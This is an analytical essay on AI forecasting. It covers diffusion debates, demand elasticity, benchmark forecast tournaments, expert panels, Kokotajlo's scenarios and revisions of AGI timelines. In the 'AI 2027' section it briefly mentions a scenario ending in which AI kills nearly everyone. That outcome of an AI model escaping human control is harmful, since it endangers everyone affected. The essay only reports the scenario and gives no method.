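4. **Some products can improve only through experience in the real world.** The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because their developers could not safely let them practise on that scale.
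5. **Tests exaggerate usefulness.** GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests legal knowledge more than the skills of a working lawyer.
6. **Work shifts as machines take it over.** Automated tasks become cheap, and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, so machines never take over most work at a single moment.
7. **People with tools can keep up.** Machines far outperform people at chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few such tasks in real life. In forecasting elections, for example, they think trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible. People could therefore stay in control of advanced AI.

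None of these premises requires AI to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor complain that some readers adopted their view because a new model had disappointed them. They point out that social effects are harder to foresee than abilities. Most observers did not expect chatbot companions, and the wave of AI election manipulation that many had predicted did not arrive. They call Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 "eerily accurate" about the technology, but he conceded that it got the social effects wrong.

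Their own thesis is hard to score. They attach no probabilities to it, and they say 2027 will be much like 2025 but decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They do accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

Some of the premises are more certain than others. Effects almost certainly depend on use, but we can't infer from this how quickly they will appear. The prediction that they will take decades depends mostly on the second, third and fourth premises, which describe how people and AI programs have behaved so far. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* separate early adoption from adaptation. For instance, individuals may first use an AI code editor to make simple apps, and much later everybody may have software made just for them. The guide adds that individual habits at least change predictably, but institutions may not change at all. Air traffic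 control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century.

### How much computing people want

Even if nothing delays adoption, cheaper computing changes the economy only if people want much more of it. The economist Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, put this in terms of the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity *E* stays constant, then

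spending = constant × price^(1 − *E*)

Quiggin assumed that computing power doubles every two years, which multiplies it by about a thousand in twenty years. The table shows how total spending changes if the price of a given amount of computing falls at the same rate.

| Elasticity | Spending after twenty years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/32 of today's |
| 0.8 | A quarter of today's |
| 1.0 | Unchanged |
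| 1.2 | 4 times today's |
| 1.5 | 32 times today's |

If the elasticity is below one, computers keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, and soon hardly matter to economic growth. If it is above one, digital methods take over more and more activities, each of which then improves as fast as computing does. Quiggin gives the example of communications, where he says the rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. His illustration, the move from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years, works out at about 50% a year for one megabit, which is still very fast. He calls the situation a knife-edge because growth stays at around 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one.

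A calculation by the economist Daniel Sichel, which David cites, shows why a sector's share of the economy matters. From 1987 to 1993, the American stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and that of software by about 15%, but they earned only 0.9% and 0.7% of national output. Multiplying growth by share gives 0.15 + 0.11, or about 0.26 percentage points of economic growth a year. With ten times the share, the same growth in computers would have added 2.6 points.

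One of Quiggin's readers objected that the elasticity of demand is a result of what computers can do, rather than a cause. Demand will be elastic only if computers can take over nearly everything. The criticism is fair, because nobody can find out the elasticity first and use it to predict the future. Another reader noted that chips for digital mobile phones existed long before the networks and habits that made the phones popular. Demand may therefore respond weakly at first and strongly later.

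Quiggin suggested that the elasticity might stay near one because, in problems like weather forecasting, each improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power. Even exponentially cheaper computing therefore brings only steady gains. He thought the elasticity had been slightly above one so far. In *Singularity review repost* (2012), he was still unconvinced that the singularity was near but did not rule out unprecedented growth. In October 2026 he republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* and called the section on elasticity the part most relevant to the current debate.

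### Why AI might spread faster than motors

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, rather than the most cautious. A program that takes instructions in ordinary language can fit into an existing job much as an assistant does. Doctors could type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether the plan missed anything, so they did not wait for hospitals to approve better sepsis software. The reply cites studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

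The comparison with motors is also imperfect because software spreads differently. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, whereas most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need for AI. Adapting an organisation to AI consists largely of writing code to connect old systems, redrafting procedures and training staff, and AI can increasingly do this work itself. Unlike a dynamo, a capable enough program might redesign the workplace that uses it, so progress in ability would also shorten the later steps of adoption.

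The AI Futures Project adds that AI companies need little outside permission to use their models for research. It expects such research to produce superhuman AI, which could then help governments cut red tape. Its members also deny that learning from experience has to be slow. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades only because today's programs learn inefficiently.

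The usage figures are less convincing than this reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows how often AI changed a treatment.

The guide also reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence of slow diffusion. But use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so one change to the product removed a barrier that had looked like human habit.

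Other barriers would remain however capable the software became. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, and a program cannot make itself a lawful company director in Kazakhstan. AI could therefore integrate itself very quickly in software but much more slowly in medicine or law. The claim that superhuman AI would remove the remaining obstacles depends on governments following its advice.

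The two sides also disagree about which part of the past is the best guide. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. Some past forecasts of acceleration have also failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth in coal production, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

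### Users, firms and code in 2026

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, or one person in seven, less than four years after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that it reached 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million. They suggested that growth would flatten once curious early users had tried the program, which looks wrong because the number of users has since grown sixfold. Their other point, that the number of users doesn't measure how much people use the program, still holds, because someone who asks one question a week counts as a user.

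Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. The share will reach 50% in a little under five years if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in under three if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Either would be much faster than electric motors, which took about two decades to go from 5% to 50%. But the motor figures measure the share of power that motors supplied, while a firm counts as using AI even if it uses very little. The share of working hours spent using AI would be a closer comparison to the motor figures.

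AI can greatly increase coding without a similar increase in the software people release or use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release. This may be because people still have to decide what to build and check that it works, or because much of the extra code has little value. The flat downloads suggest that making programs easier to write does not make users want many more of them.

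These results do not prove that AI's effect on software is small. Each release may be better than before, and tools people write for their own office may never appear in the count. Firms could also be in the early part of a J-curve. But a forecaster who correctly predicted the 180% and assumed that output would rise as much would have overestimated the rise in output by a factor of six.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

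A forecast about people can change what they do. Moore's law, for example, helped to bring about the progress it predicted. From the 1990s, chip companies drew up shared plans based on the expected doubling, and suppliers developed equipment to meet the dates. Fisher and Severini warn that the belief that transformative AI is inevitable could have a similar effect, because it gives companies and countries a reason to race to be first.

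A forecast can also fail because people act on it. A warning of mass unemployment, for example, may lead a government to retrain workers early enough to prevent it. Forecasters can always give this explanation when their predictions fail, as some people have done for the doomsday equation.

Herbert Simon showed in 1954, in a paper on election polls, that a published forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. Suppose some harm has a 40% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability *p* leads people to take precautions that reduce the risk by half of *p*. The actual risk is then

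0.40 − 0.5*p*

This equals *p* when *p* is about 0.27, so a forecaster who publishes 27% will be right.

Simon's result holds only if the reaction to a forecast varies smoothly with the number published. Suppose instead that the government acts only if the published risk is 30% or more, and its action cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. If a forecaster publishes 40%, the government acts and the risk falls to 10%. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 40%. No single number is correct, but the forecaster can still say that the risk is 40% without action and 10% with it. Few of the famous predictions about AI take this conditional form.

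### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason for doubting long-range forecasts in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods because people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the claim about knowledge with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, this person has to describe a wheel, and by doing so invents it.

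Popper's argument applies to forecasts about society only to the extent that the outcome depends on new knowledge. He thought economists, for instance, could still predict what would happen under stated conditions.

Popper's argument also allows forecasts of what an invention will do, as opposed to how it will work. Simon predicted a computer chess champion without knowing how to build one, and was wrong only about the date. Forecasters can sometimes predict a rate of progress as well. The cost of transistors, for example, kept falling through a long series of inventions that nobody could have described in advance. Popper's argument therefore does not rule out predicting human-level AI, but it does weaken any predicted date that depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the kind of progress that Armstrong and Sotala called insight as opposed to grind.

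Life after a major invention is even harder to predict in detail. Narayanan and Kapoor say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Vinge argued that minds greater than ours would make the future similarly hard to foresee, but ordinary human discoveries are enough to do that. People also discover how to use a machine only after they have it. In 1899 anyone could have predicted that electric motors would get cheaper, but a forecaster would have had to work out the new layout of the factory to predict how they would raise output.

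## Forecasts made since 2021: progress underestimated, dates revised both ways

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI programs would do on four tests over the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best program at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

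The founders of AI mostly expected too much too soon. Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated how quickly AI programs would improve. Predicted dates for human-level AI have moved both earlier and later, sometimes within a few months.

### Steinhardt's four tests

Steinhardt used Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people gave a best guess and probabilities for a range of scores.

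| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On MATH and MMLU, the result fell outside the range that the forecasters were 90% confident would contain it. The prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software did not allow very wide ranges. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, for a forecast without that restriction. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would pass 50% even by 2026.

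Google published the 50.3% result on the last day that counted. If it had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. A single deadline is a poor test when progress comes in jumps, but the forecasts for later years were also too low. The forecasters expected 21% by June 2023, when the score was 69.6%, and 52% by June 2025. Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus a similar question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and the site recorded a score of 94.8% by the start of 2025.

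In 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts from a large tournament, the superforecasters from that tournament, and Hypermind. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

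A year earlier, he had thought AI experts were worse at forecasting than Hypermind's forecasters. He suggests that he had based this view on casual conversations, whereas the experts in the tournament gave numbers and had some incentive to be right. His ranking rests on only two tests. The tournament had also asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so he had to judge its participants against Metaculus's newer forecasts rather than actual results.

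### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

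| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists were less wrong, giving the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from better language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and together they would favour the specialists by only about 3 to 1.

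Across all 38 questions that had come due, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The specialists' optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on other topics. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

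Individual participants in both groups did worse than two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Neither the people most worried about AI nor the least worried can therefore cite their record on these questions as support. The evidence is limited, because 38 questions is a small sample and many of them were about slow-moving or unlikely events, so skill at short-range forecasting may still be useful over longer periods.

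Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Participants who were most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when no result could soon prove them wrong.

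The next group of questions has a 2030 deadline. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### A panel that keeps being surprised

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI scientists, company staff, economists, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies. It also found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

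The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best program to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the institute published these forecasts.

The test's problem set changes, however, and a reader noted that the relevant set had only 15 problems. The best earlier programs had each solved one of them, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A program that solves a third of such problems in the long run would solve from two to eight of 15 about 95% of the time. The 14% forecast is wrong as written, because the question will resolve at 33% or higher, but five problems are weak evidence that programming ability arrived five years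 early.

A later LEAP survey asked experts to forecast a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In April 2026 the figure for 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

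The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts. Over nine months, their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. So although they underestimated progress in the past, they may not be underestimating it now.

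Survey results on AI also need careful reading. Respondents to one LEAP question predicted what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented these predictions as the probabilities of the three scenarios, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. The predicted shares can differ from the probabilities, because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

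### Who came closest

A survey by the website AI Digest shows that good forecasts were possible over a single year. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted results for the end of that year. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, making them far more optimistic about AI than most forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

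| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

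Their forecasts of test scores were fairly good, with errors in both directions, but their forecasts of revenue and public concern were much worse. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, and even the more optimistic respondents who explained their reasoning had mostly expected it to double or triple. As in the tournament, accuracy was no guide to whose long-range view was right, since people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner.

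A forecaster who did well one year could still underestimate progress the next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third among the 421, made new predictions in mid-January 2026. She reviews them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and writes that, by early March, her forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too low.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By his estimate, what the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen. Those forecasts were therefore at most a year too early, but a ten-year forecast wrong by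 the same factor of three would be twenty years too early. Todd has an interest in the result, because critics had accused his 2025 article on AGI by 2030 of repeating company hype.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, offers two explanations for why people with excellent records of forecasting politics did badly on AI. The first is that superforecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust a little, while in AI it may have worked better to trust one big idea, the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data. That would favour the hedgehogs who did worst in Tetlock's early work. The second is that all the misses may be one unlucky error, because progress in mathematics, programming and language tends to happen at the same time.

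The 2025 survey supports a less dramatic account. Many respondents extended recent trends, though they did not all believe in one theory, and the median forecast was close to the result on most tests. It was furthest below the result on cybersecurity. Some of the respondents who explained their cybersecurity forecasts had ignored the trend because the test seemed hard, while others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

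Forecasting may be another area where AI has progressed faster than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters at predicting world events. The median superforecaster had expected AI to beat superforecasters on this test by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new AI systems with forecasts people made in 2024. The company has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, since people and machines did not answer the same questions at the same time.

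### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI with a chapter for each year.

| Year in the story | What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies tune language models into chatbots that people pay to talk to | Nearly right, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and its paid version in February 2023 |
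| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and there is enormous hype | Right about the hype and close on cost, since GPT-4 cost over $100 million |
| 2024 | Companies refine existing models instead of building much bigger ones, and the hype begins to fade | Partly right about the models, wrong about the hype |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, as well as human experts | About three years too late, since Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
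| 2025 | Letting models work longer before answering matters more than making them bigger | Right, and slightly late, since OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work, but world economic growth has not sped up | Right |
| 2026 | AI propaganda has helped to split the internet into separate ideological territories | Did not happen in that form |

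The essay is much more accurate than most of the older forecasts in this history, and it describes how developers would make progress as well as when. It gives no probabilities, so nobody can score it formally. It is also famous partly because its predictions turned out well, and nobody has collected the comparable stories from 2021 that turned out badly. The essay therefore shows that someone could foresee these years in some detail, but not how often such attempts succeed.

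### "AI 2027" and its moving dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario with more precise dates. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, speeds up AI research, and far surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. In one ending it kills nearly everyone, and in the other people keep control. The scenario was not quite a forecast, since Kokotajlo's own median at publication was 2028 and some of his co-authors expected these events later.

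In early 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on a test of repairing software by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. If all progress after the scenario's publication ran at 65% of the predicted speed, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028, a year late, and the final stage in the spring of 2029. This calculation assumes that the delay stays proportional, but in the scenario AI speeds up its own development, so an early delay could grow or shrink later.

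In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In April 2026 the project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, after faster progress on long software tasks. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", which could do all the programming at an AI company, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

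The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) contains a simple model that shows why such dates are unstable. Let *u* be today's coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every *d* months, the time until uplift reaches some higher level *U* is

time = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates today's uplift at 2, meaning that programmers work twice as fast. He takes his lower bound, 1.04, from a METR study that found a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks this range is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. The table shows how much these estimates move the date if *d* is six months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

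| Uplift today | Date compared with Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | 28 months later |
| 1.2 | 14 months later |
| 2 | The same |
| 4 | 10 months earlier |

These differences do not depend on *U*, the level at which coding counts as automated. So people who agree about the future rate of progress can make forecasts that differ by three years because they disagree about how useful AI is now.

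### Metaculus, LEAP and the definition of AGI

On Metaculus, the expected date of the "first general AI system" was about fifty years away in 2020. By the end of 2024, the median had moved decades earlier, to 2031. By late July 2026, it had moved more than a year later, to October 2032, although AI was passing many tests sooner than forecasters had expected.

In the spring of 2026, experts on the LEAP panel gave a much later date, though part of the difference comes from the questions' different criteria for success.

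| Forecast | What the AI must do | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | All the programming at an AI company | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | Pass a text-based Turing test, do well in school mathematics and word puzzles, and learn a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI", July 2026 | Pass a long, adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car, answer exam questions in many fields and write programs | October 2032 |
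| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI by a different test, in which judges try to tell the AI apart from a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. The group gave AGI by that definition about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. An AI could pass this test and still fail LEAP's test in a single occupation, such as one that requires managing a project for a year.

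LEAP's 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the date applies only if they do. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability must reach 62.5%. The panel's conditional medians are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point around 2057. This is approximate because medians from many people do not combine exactly, but the unconditional date is clearly later than the one in the headlines. The institute's summary also defines AGI differently in a footnote, as outperforming the best people on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

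Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because forecasts also differ on METR's measure, where everyone is predicting the same thing. The median LEAP expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, which several groups estimated in 2026, this would take less than six months from May 2026, and at the older rate of one every seven months, it would take ten. The experts gave most of their answers before the 3.1-hour result came out, but they must also have expected progress to slow sharply. METR's current tasks are too short to measure the most capable systems reliably, so it is hard to check who was right.

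### Claims that the singularity has begun

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that people had "entered the Singularity". Neither gave a test that could prove him wrong. Gary Marcus replied that none of the usual definitions had been met. The evidence since then supports Marcus on some definitions more than others.

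- **Accelerating change.** Altman's claim fits this meaning best. He describes a series of improvements that each seem manageable to the people living through them. Progress on METR's tasks has sped up, since the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four.
- **An event horizon.** If people could no longer foresee what was coming, the forecasts for 2025 should have failed badly. Instead, the median forecaster came within a few points on several tests.
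- **An intelligence explosion.** Good's machine designs better machines without human help. The dispute over whether AI makes programmers 4% or 300% faster is about AI as an assistant, which could be the start of an explosion or an ordinary gain in productivity.

Altman also predicted in his essay that systems that "can figure out novel insights" would arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. Programs have since produced many new mathematical proofs, which supports the 2026 prediction, at least in mathematics. The robot prediction is still open, and it is rather vague because robots already do tasks in the real world.

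The most disputed forecast of 2026 was also about mathematics. That summer, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year. In September OpenAI claimed a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astral Codex Ten counts the 5% forecast as a failure. The institute that awards the million-dollar prize for each problem waits at least two years after a solution is published, so a question that depends on the prize could not be settled in 2026.

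In the same month, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a more careful warning. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. This is easier to test than Altman's takeoff, because people can compare the projects AI completes with those that take researchers months. But "some tentative extrapolations suggest" is not a probability, so readers would learn little about the researchers' judgment if the forecast failed in 2028.

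### What frequent revision shows

Forecasters should revise their dates when new evidence arrives, even if frequent changes make them look unreliable. One way to judge revisions is by whether anyone could have predicted them, since a forecaster who knows that next year's date will be earlier should move it now. Steinhardt's 2021 forecasters underestimated performance on MATH year after year, which suggests a mistake in how they thought about progress. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions, so it does not show the same one-sided error. The dates in the AI Impacts surveys have moved earlier all three times, but this is weak evidence of such an error, because three revisions that are equally likely to go either way will all go the same way a quarter of the time.

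There is also a limit to how much a well-calibrated forecaster should change their mind. Suppose they give an event a probability *p* of happening by a fixed date. If they square each later change in that probability and add up the squares until the question is settled, the total should average

*p* × (1 − *p*)

If an event starts at 50%, the squared changes in a rational forecaster's probability should add up to 0.25, on average, by the time the outcome is known. A change of ten percentage points adds 0.01, so about 25 such changes would be normal. A forecaster who regularly makes hundreds is reacting to noise. This test could be applied to Metaculus, which keeps its past probabilities, but not to authors who publish only a median year.

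A small change in beliefs can move a median year a long way. The LEAP experts' conditional probability of AGI rises from 25% by 2039 to 50% by 2050, or about 2.3 percentage points a year. If news raised the probability they gave for every year in that period by five points, their median would move about two years earlier. A newspaper might report this as a major change in expert opinion, although the experts' 25% and 75% dates would still be 26 years apart.
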